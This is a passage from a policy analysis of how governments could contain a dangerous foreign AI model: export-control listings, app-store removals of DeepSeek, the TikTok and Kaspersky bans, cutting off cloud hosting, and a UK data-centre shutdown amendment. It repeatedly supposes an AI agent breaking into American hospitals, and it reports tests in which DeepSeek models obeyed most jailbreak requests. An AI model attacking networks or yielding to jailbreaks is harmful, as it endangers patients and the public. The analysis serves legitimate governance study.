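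The EU has a similar law, limited to certain American sanctions on countries such as Iran and Cuba. In 2018 Deutsche Telekom, which did about half its business in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's branch in Hamburg. Three years later, the EU's highest court ruled that a company may not drop a customer to comply with those sanctions unless it has permission. The court also ruled that judges must consider whether obeying the EU law would cost the company too much.

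## Export-control listings

Sberbank found it harder to get advanced chips than to replace its foreign banks. The main US tool for limiting what particular foreign firms can buy is the Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Suppliers need a licence to send a listed firm the goods, software or technology named in its entry, and BIS usually starts from a presumption of refusal.

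### How a firm gets onto the list

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The list now also covers foreigners whose activities conflict with American national security or foreign policy. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), a firm that has broken no export rule can be listed if there is a significant risk that it will become involved in such activities. BIS could therefore list an AI developer before its model had done any damage. The list cannot include Americans, so BIS cannot use it against a domestic developer.

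A committee from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decides who goes on the list. The Treasury gives advice but has no vote, according to BIS's *End-User Review Committee (ERC)*. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a firm, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a firm, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

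BIS can publish the entry without asking for comments first. The committee can also skip publication and notify a company by "is-informed" letter, which Lutnick used against Anthropic. If the departments agree, the rules allow them to act within days.

### What an entry covers

Many entries require a licence for everything "subject to" American export rules. That includes any item in the United States and any American-made item abroad, even one that has changed hands several times. A foreign-made product usually counts if controlled American components or software make up more than 25% of its value. Even a product with no American parts may count if its maker used certain American technology or equipment to produce it. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American equipment, so this last rule gives the US government some control over most of the world's advanced chips.

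An Entity List entry covers products made abroad with US technology only if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) specifically extends it to them. When BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make Huawei's chips. BIS widened the rule to cover those chips in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. For AI and supercomputing firms, BIS now extends an entry by adding a "footnote 4" to it, as it did in January 2025 with the Chinese chip designer Sophgo.

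Much business with a listed firm remains legal. BIS advises American companies to be cautious but does not forbid dealing with the firm. They may buy from it because BIS's powers cover only what goes to the firm, as BIS's *Can I purchase items from a company that is listed* explains. Banks may move the firm's money unless they know that a payment supports an illegal export. The rules do not cover published open-source software, so a listed developer can keep using the free tools that most AI companies rely on.

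### A listing in an emergency

Suppose a hosted model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were breaking into American hospitals, and BIS listed the company that afternoon. The attacks would continue on the chips DeepSeek already had. Suppliers would need a licence to send it American spare parts, but that would matter only as its machines failed. Americans could still use and pay for DeepSeek's app, and anyone could still download the weights of its open models.

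Listing a Chinese developer also adds less to existing restrictions than listing most others. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, listed or not. A listing extends the licence requirement to older chips, commercial software and other equipment. It would do more harm to a developer in a country that can buy American chips freely, and most of all if that developer had ordered its chips but not yet received them.

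### Zhipu and DeepSeek

On 16 January 2025, the committee added Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM family of language models, and several of its subsidiaries to the list (Federal Register, 2025). The committee's stated reason was that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation, according to the copy of the rule on frtracker.app. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, because it had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*).

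Zhipu has kept growing since its export-control listing. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5 and published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. The export controls may still have held it back, since it might have built better models with more American hardware. But if GLM-4.5 had been dangerous, listing Zhipu six months earlier would not have prevented the model's release.

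The committee approved the DeepSeek entry in 2025, but in June 2026 the administration was still holding it back to avoid friction with Beijing. According to the Reuters report that Stan recounts, the committee had also approved entries for the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The committee's rules set a deadline for voting but none for publishing the result, and by June the delay had lasted at least five months.

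### Megaspeed and Alibaba

In November 2026 BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because it thought they might pass advanced chips to forbidden users. Most belong to or are linked with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site. BIS filed the listing well over a year later, on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the rule on a "significant risk" of diversion, without alleging that any took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

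One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites corporate records showing that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June 2024. Megaspeed started importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit on computing power that Alibaba would rent. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and has promised to fight the listing.

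Alibaba's denial could be true even if the chips were always meant for its use. The company could have trained models remotely from China while the chips stayed in South-East Asia, and BIS had long treated that as legal in its published opinions.

The listing probably had little effect on Nvidia's own sales to Megaspeed, which had ended 17 months earlier, but it requires other suppliers, such as server makers and resellers, to get a licence. The chips Megaspeed already has can keep running unless Singapore or another host country acts. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken local law.

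### The Pentagon's separate list

Alibaba itself is on a different American list. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it, the search company Baidu and others to its list of "Chinese military companies", which then had 188 names. The main legal effect is that the Pentagon may no longer sign contracts with listed companies. Other Americans may still supply them, invest in them and use their products.

Legal experts told Liu (2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*) that the Pentagon's blacklist harms companies' reputations and could lead to limits on American investment. Alibaba's shares fell by 1.43% on the day of the report, while Baidu's rose slightly. Both companies reject the military label. The blacklist is a weaker way to contain a model than an Entity List entry because it does not restrict the developer's supplies.

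### Renting chips and using models remotely

Export law developed around goods that cross borders, so it fits remote computing badly. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software on an American server that foreigners could use but not download, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that would need a licence to be shipped to it in China.

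BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a lot of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre abroad also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

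BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions. Lutnick judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The remote-access rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading them over several buildings. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company training a leading model needs many times that number, so the rule could slow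 it down. But one or two servers with eight H100s each can run many of the largest open-weight models, so the ten engineers with rented servers could stay far below the limit.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by extending export law to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. The November rule works through licences for sending chips abroad, but the Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself, including access to chips inside the United States. Rozenshtein writes that the House passed the bill in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet. The Senate does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

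The bill would also strengthen the legal basis for orders like the one against Fable 5 by settling that export law can cover remote access. BIS would still need a reason to treat a particular model as controlled. The November rule formally removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created and BIS had never enforced.

Neither measure would stop Americans from using a dangerous foreign model, because both regulate foreigners' access to American technology.

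### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

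Officials and people close to the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped China. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

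An Entity List entry is poorly suited to stopping distillation. The copier needs only an account with the American company and many answers from its model, and under BIS's older opinions, using a hosted model this way is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act might change that if it passes. For now, American developers have to find and close the accounts themselves, which is difficult if the copier uses many accounts under false names.

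BIS does not appear to have listed any of the six companies over distillation by early December. The October sanctions on Zhisuan concerned stolen files, and BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary over chips.

### China's retaliation

China has answered American export controls with controls of its own. On 2 December 2024 BIS listed 140 companies, most of them in China's chip industry. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

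The largest clash followed an attempt to close a gap in the Entity List. A listing does not normally cover a firm's legally separate subsidiaries, although a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent is probably breaking the law. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended listings to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, much as financial sanctions already do. Exporters could then no longer rely on the government's screening list alone, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* warns, and would have to research who owned their customers.

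Within two weeks China announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. Some of the controls applied to goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China thus claimed the same kind of power over foreign-made goods that the United States uses against Chinese companies. At the end of October Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended the new rare-earth controls and its ban on the three metals.

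The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, after BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end date from 9 November 2026. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. China's own suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and the American extension suggests that the US government expected them to continue. China never suspended the licensing rules for seven rare earths that it introduced in April 2025, so it can still slow supplies if the truce fails. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listed developer can have a legally separate subsidiary buy American equipment for the subsidiary's own use, unless BIS lists the subsidiary too.

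### Slow pressure and bargaining

The argument for listings is stronger when the aim is to limit what a developer can do in a few years. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after it lost TSMC's chips and sold its Honor phone brand. Alibaba also seems to be affected by the shortage of American chips. It expects growth in its AI revenue to slow in 2027 before recovering by 2028. ChinaTechNews reports that Alibaba is counting on its own chips to reduce the long-term effect of American limits on remote access.

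Critics reply that listings push the targeted companies to do without American suppliers. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, said that listings had done little to slow China's progress and had encouraged its companies to develop their own technology. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which wants the restrictions lifted, but Huawei's recovery supports part of the argument. By 2024 the company's revenue was close to its 2020 peak, and it was selling AI chips to Chinese developers. The restrictions may have set Chinese AI back for several years but left the United States with less to withhold in a later crisis.

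Cutting off supplies can also force a company to negotiate. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. BIS used a denial order, which is harsher than an Entity List entry. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. By July it had paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board, and BIS lifted the ban. ZTE needed a constant supply of American parts to make its products, whereas an AI developer can keep selling access to a model using the chips it already has.

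BIS could offer to remove a developer from the list in exchange for a shutdown. But any of the four departments could block the removal, at least until a higher committee or the President overruled that department, and the licence requirement would stay in force during the review. So a developer might reasonably want the President's promise before switching off its model.

The unpublished entry for DeepSeek may be more useful for bargaining, because the administration can threaten to publish it without persuading the committee again. If a DeepSeek model were attacking American hospitals, Washington could give Beijing a few days to stop it before the entry took effect. But Chinese officials would know that fear of retaliation had kept the entry unpublished so far, so they would probably believe the threat only if the attack was harming the United States more than another round of mineral controls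 would.

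## Market bans and removal from app stores

Export-control listings don't stop people from downloading a foreign developer's app, so a state that wants to cut off access can pressure Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores. Those stores supply most phone apps outside China, and the companies can remove an app in one country while keeping it in the rest. Both companies also have staff and money almost everywhere, so they are much easier to pressure than a developer like DeepSeek.

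The pressure a state can put on app stores depends on its laws. Some regulators can only send a notice, which the store may refuse to act on, while others can issue a binding order. A legislature can also pass a statute that penalises stores and hosting companies for carrying a product.

### Germany's notice to Apple and Google

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions, uploaded files and location data to servers in China. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, concluded that these transfers broke the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop sending the data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw the app from German stores (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). DeepSeek, which had no office in the EU, did not comply. The Edge Singapore (2025) reports that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have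 collected it in China.

On 27 June she notified Apple and Google that the app was "illegal content" under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal material to the company that hosts it. The company has to make a decision and explain it, but it doesn't have to agree. However, if the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the company can no longer claim that it didn't know, and it may become liable for the material if it ignores the notice.

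Kamp's notice required a detailed legal examination. The GDPR limits "transfers" of personal data to countries without equivalent protection, and she accused DeepSeek of breaking those limits. Christakis replies in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that DeepSeek's users send their data directly to China themselves, and that this is not a transfer under the EU data-protection board's guidelines. DeepSeek would still have to obey the rest of the GDPR, including its security rules. But Kamp also objected to DeepSeek passing the data on to other Chinese companies for processing, and that step may count as a transfer even if the first one doesn't.

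Christakis also thinks she used the wrong procedure. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarizes his argument, contrasting the notice with an order under Article 9 of the same Act, which would be binding and open to appeal. He would keep such orders as a last resort against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate. But Article 9 only regulates the form of an order. The power to issue one has to come from another EU or national law, and it isn't clear that Kamp had that power.

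Apple and Google both refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. Kamp planned to complain through the stores' own appeal systems. If that failed, she could take the dispute to an outside settlement body, whose decisions would not bind the stores either. The result of the complaint is unclear. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the app was still in both German stores in late January 2026, almost nine months after her first request.

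### South Korea's negotiated suspension

South Korea had DeepSeek's app removed from its app stores within a month of its Korean launch on 15 January 2025. DeepSeek had no representative in the country, so the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent its questions by email. It found that DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to a company in the ByteDance group without their consent. The commission recommended a pause, and DeepSeek stopped new downloads at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025).

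The withdrawal was voluntary, so the stores never had to decide whether to remove the app. The commission told The Korea Daily that a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined." DW's *DeepSeek* (2025) notes that people who already had the app could keep using it. The website also stayed open.

DeepSeek made most of the changes while the commission was still investigating. It let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, wrote a Korean privacy policy, added age checks and, on 10 April, stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance company. The commission published its findings on 24 April and asked DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had already sent and establish a legal basis for any future transfers abroad. DeepSeek could then decide for itself when to return, an official told Asia Business Daily. According to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger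 regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025), the commission might open a formal investigation if DeepSeek refused the recommendations.

The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The commission seems to have required fairly little for the app's return. The Sun Malaysia's *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* reports the commission's view that DeepSeek was free to return after "at least partially reflecting" the recommendations. The recommendations then became binding, and DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance.

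Christakis and Raj attribute the difference from Europe partly to the commission's reputation. The commission had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and in November 2024 it fined Meta 21.6 billion won, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. They also suggest that DeepSeek valued the Korean market more than any single European one.

Another likely reason is that Korea asked for less. DeepSeek could satisfy Korea by writing a privacy policy and cutting off one supplier, without moving its servers, whereas Kamp objected to its storing German users' data in China at all. DeepSeek also obeyed a small demand from a European regulator. Greece's data-protection authority ordered it on 21 May 2025 to appoint an EU representative, and it did so a week later. A demand to stop offering the model would be much harder for a developer to accept.

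In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, India's government issued binding orders banning 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users. TikTok disappeared from Apple's and Google's Indian stores the next day. The government could act so quickly because Indian law lets it block online services on security grounds without going to court first.

### The TikTok law

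In April 2024 the US Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American business. After that deadline, an app store or hosting company that helped distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States could owe up to $5,000 for each user who got access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was around $850 billion. The law did not penalise the users.

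TikTok challenged the law on free-speech grounds, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The court accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on so many Americans, and that the law did not target any particular message. The same reasoning could support a ban on a foreign chatbot that stores Americans' questions abroad, but it would not support a ban on model weights that people run on their own computers, because those send nothing back to the developer.

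TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to its successor, but TikTok wanted a firmer promise for its suppliers. Donald Trump offered one the next day, on the eve of his inauguration, and the service returned after roughly half a day. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to restore the app, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

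The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump instead signed five orders between January and September 2025 telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. A deal that closed on 22 January 2026 put the American app in a new company in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company.

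The threat of penalties made the app stores act at once, but its effect depended on the President's willingness to enforce it. A forced sale can address the fear that the Chinese government will access users' data, but a model that helps people hack into hospitals would be just as dangerous under an American owner.

Congress would probably have to pass a new law to ban a foreign chatbot or remove it from app stores. Apart from ByteDance's own apps, the TikTok law covers only services with more than a million monthly users on which people can see what other users post, and most chatbots don't show users each other's posts. The President must also publish a finding that such a service is a significant threat to national security, and the owner then has 270 days to sell it.

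### The Kaspersky ban

The Commerce Department can ban some foreign technology without a new law. Under a 2019 executive order, it may prohibit dealings in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, if the dealings pose an unacceptable risk. In June 2024, Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, became the first company whose products it banned under this power. Antivirus software needs deep access to the computers it protects, and officials feared that Russia could use that access to spy or to install harmful code. Kaspersky denied that it was a threat.

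The department announced the ban on 20 June. Kaspersky had to stop signing up American customers on 20 July and stop sending them updates on 29 September. People could legally go on using the software, but an antivirus program that no longer gets updates for new viruses soon loses most of its value. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved about a million customers to another company's product, UltraAV. Some were surprised to find it had installed itself. Google also removed Kaspersky's apps from its store in other countries, although the ban applied only in the United States.

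A hundred days from announcement to final cut-off is fairly quick, but the decision took much longer. The Justice Department had referred the case in 2021, and Commerce reached a preliminary decision only in October 2023. Kaspersky then had a chance to respond.

Commerce next used the rules in January 2025 against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, including automated-driving software. It is unclear whether Commerce applied them to any Chinese AI model in 2026, though that would be a little surprising given the delay over DeepSeek's Entity List entry.

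On paper, the Commerce Department's rules are well suited to a foreign model because they cover the use of a product as well as its sale. Commerce could therefore try to stop American businesses from running a Chinese company's model weights. But the 2019 executive order behind the rules depends on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), so a ban under it, unlike the TikTok law, could be challenged under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

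### Bans on government devices

Governments can ban a product from their own computers without an app store's help. The US House of Representatives told staff not to use DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, within days of the app's rise. The Pentagon, NASA and many US states imposed their own bans. Countries including Australia, Taiwan, Japan, Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands restricted its use by officials. A bill to ban DeepSeek throughout the US federal government had not passed by January 2026, nearly a year after its introduction, but agencies had mostly acted without it.

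Governments can impose these bans quickly because they are acting as employers. The bans directly protect only official data. Some private companies followed, including Toyota in Japan and Telstra in Australia.

Most of the bans covered the app and website, but in August 2025 the US Department of Energy also prohibited downloaded DeepSeek weights on its devices. Running the weights locally keeps data away from China, but it doesn't fix faults in the model. Christakis cites tests in which the Commerce Department's CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and tried 17 well-known jailbreaks. The models complied with 94% to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models.

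### What removal leaves in place

When an app leaves a store, copies already on people's phones usually keep working. They stop receiving updates, but this matters less for a chatbot than for an antivirus program because the developer can still update the chatbot's model on its own servers. New users can go to the website instead. In Italy, where DeepSeek withdrew its app from the stores in January 2025, the regulator found that the website and existing accounts still worked. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store, and TikTok began offering its app to Americans that way in February 2025.

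Businesses can use DeepSeek's models without the app. They can send requests through the company's API, or build products on the open weights without dealing with the company. Christakis counts more than a thousand models on Hugging Face derived from DeepSeek's R1. A regulator would have to act separately against the companies that use them. The EU may be able to do this for online platforms. MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told lawmakers that building in DeepSeek's models, which censor some subjects, could break the Digital Services Act.

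DeepSeek lost most of its daily users in South Korea before it was removed from app stores on 15 February 2025, so removal explains less of the decline than one might expect. The app had 191,556 daily users on 28 January and 74,688 a week later, according to Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'*. New installations also fell sharply. During this period, ministries and companies were warning people about the app, and the initial excitement was fading.

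Sankyung Today's *ChatGPT Sees Surge in Domestic Users Amid DeepSeek Controversy* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's daily users in Korea rose from 760,776 on 16 February to 829,459 on the 17th, when the regulator announced the suspension. The 16th was a Sunday, so the rise may only reflect people returning to work. ChatGPT's weekly figures had also been rising since January.

TikTok is a better test of what happens to existing users. In late January 2025, when its service was back but Apple and Google still refused to carry the app, the internet company Cloudflare measured American traffic to TikTok at only about 10% below its earlier level. The loss would presumably grow over time, as people bought new phones and couldn't reinstall the app.

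Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose 960% worldwide in the nine months after R1's release. Christakis and Raj contrast this growth with DeepSeek's low use in Europe and North America, where they think bans and warnings held it back. The warnings may have reduced use, but removal from app stores can explain very little of the difference, because the app stayed in most Western stores. ChatGPT and other American chatbots were also well established in both regions. DeepSeek's highest market shares outside China were in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American companies offer little competition.

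### Should app stores judge foreign law?

The main objection to notices like Kamp's is that Apple and Google have to act as judges. To answer her, the stores had to decide whether data collection by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was a transfer under the GDPR, which specialists dispute. They had no power to investigate DeepSeek, and the users who would lose the app had no say. The Cross-Border Data Forum also warns that regulators in different EU countries might send conflicting notices about the same app.

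App stores have already removed apps at governments' request. Apple took down more than 1,400 apps in 2022 in response to government demands, nearly all of them in China. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese store. In October 2025 it removed ICEBlock, an American app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it and without waiting for a court order.

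These examples show that removal is practical, but they are not very reassuring about how the stores decide. Apple has a lot to lose in China and in Washington, and less to fear from a Berlin data-protection office that can only send a notice. If the stores decide based on who is asking, they will ignore well-founded notices from weak regulators and comply with bad ones from powerful governments.

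A binding order would fix much of this, because a public authority would make the legal decision, a court could review it, and the store would only have to carry it out. In an emergency, the authority could order the removal first and defend it in court within days, if the law already gave it that power.

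## Cutting off cloud hosting and downloads of model weights

Removing an app leaves the model running on its servers. To stop the model, a state has to get the company that runs those servers to shut it down, and that is often a cloud company rather than the developer. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of companies and individuals may be running the model.

### The route of a single request

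Suppose a nurse in Leeds asks a foreign developer's chatbot a question. Her internet provider carries the request, often to a relay company such as Cloudflare, which filters out junk traffic and passes on the rest. The developer's front-end servers check her account, log the request and send the text to machines with AI chips, which hold the model's weights and compute the answer. The answer travels back the same way. The developer may own these machines, rent them from a cloud company or pay another firm to run the model.

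Only the company that controls the AI chips can stop the model. An internet provider can cut off only its own customers, and a relay company can disrupt the service only until the developer finds another relay, as X did when it briefly returned to Brazil. The developer can also easily replace front-end servers, which are ordinary computers. AI chips are scarcer, and a chatbot with millions of users needs thousands of them.

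The chips matter even more when a model is attacking someone, because an agent breaking into a hospital sends its traffic directly from the machines it runs on, without using app stores or front-end servers.

### Three places a model can run

| Where the model runs | Whom the US government could order | Main legal tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud in the United States | The cloud company | Sanctions, injunction, search warrant | Shutdown, if the developer has no other servers |
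| An American cloud company's servers in a third country | The company's American headquarters | Sanctions, injunction | The same, unless the host country or a local subsidiary resists |
| A Chinese cloud in China | Nobody who controls the servers | A request to Beijing | Access cut-off at best |

In the United States, a sanctions order would make it illegal for a cloud company to keep serving the developer. A court could also issue an injunction against the developer, which binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the developer break it. In October 2020 Microsoft got a federal court order against TrickBot, a network of hacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Hosting companies in several countries then disabled 62 of the 69 control servers Microsoft had found. The criminals set up 59 more, and the hosts disabled all but one of those within days, but TrickBot survived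 for more than a year.

Control servers are cheap, so TrickBot's operators could keep replacing them. A large AI service would be much harder to move. Even Parler, an American social network that needed no AI chips, was offline for about five weeks after Amazon stopped hosting it in January 2021. The ten engineers need only a server or two, so they could probably move in an afternoon.

If a harmful AI system runs on servers in Frankfurt, American officers need Germany's consent to enter the building. But if an American cloud company runs the servers, it can suspend the account from its headquarters, so the US government only has to enforce its order at home. Microsoft similarly cut off Nayara Energy in India to comply with EU sanctions. Most American sanctions bind a company's foreign branches but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. Even so, a German subsidiary would probably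 suspend the account, because it depends on headquarters for software and American staff are not allowed to help it serve the customer.

When the model runs on a Chinese cloud in China, the United States can order only the American companies that carry its traffic to stop, which blocks some users. The United States could also threaten the cloud company's business elsewhere. Alibaba has data centres in Virginia and California, and might drop a small customer in Hangzhou to keep them. But it earns most of its cloud revenue in China, where the law punishes companies for carrying out foreign sanctions.

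Chinese developers differ in where they host their models. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. Zhipu has told customers that its international service, Z.ai, operates from Singapore, so American influence over it depends on who owns the servers there. By early 2026 Alibaba was offering its Qwen models from Beijing, Singapore and Virginia, with an option to keep all processing in the United States. An American order could close the Virginia service, but Alibaba could serve the same customers from Singapore.

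A privacy policy is weak evidence of where a model runs, since a company can store conversations in one country and run the model on rented chips in another. A government would have to trace the machines running the model before ordering anyone to stop hosting it.

### What a cloud company knows about its customers

A cloud company may not know that it is hosting the model a government wants to stop. If it offers the model as a ready-made service, it loaded the weights itself and knows where they are. But many customers rent machines and install their own software. The company can see how many chips they use, how much data they move and who pays the bill, but it generally promises not to look at their files. The customer named on the bill may be a reseller or a shell company.

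Microsoft had this difficulty with a customer it knew well. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without opening the unit's files. Seven weeks after the article, it announced that it had found evidence for parts of the story and had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings.

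In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department published a draft three years later. It would have required companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to check who really owned the account. It would also have let the department restrict or ban accounts belonging to particular foreigners, or to customers in countries with a record of supplying hackers.

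The draft would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with hacking. This requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Biden left office without a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the training reports but left his own 2021 order in place. The department does not appear to have finished the rule by early December 2026.

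Even if finalized, the rule would have left a large gap. Cloud companies would have learned more about their customers, but the AI reports covered only training, so a group that downloaded a trained model and used it for hacking would not have triggered one. Criminals can also use stolen identities or rent from a cloud outside the United States. The rule would have been most useful after an attack, when investigators had traced the traffic to an American cloud and wanted to know who was paying for the machines.

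BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 gives data centres abroad a new reason to find out who owns their customers, but only for customers who rent a lot of computing power.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving British ministers a direct power over data centres. He wanted to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting important computer networks. Eleven MPs from several parties supported him, as did Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation.

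Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a "catastrophic risk", defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe harm to human life on a large scale, or significant damage to national security.

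Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give ministers a secure way to contact them and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failing to meet these duties would be a crime, and officials could then close the premises or turn off the systems. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. An operator whose systems officials had turned off could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

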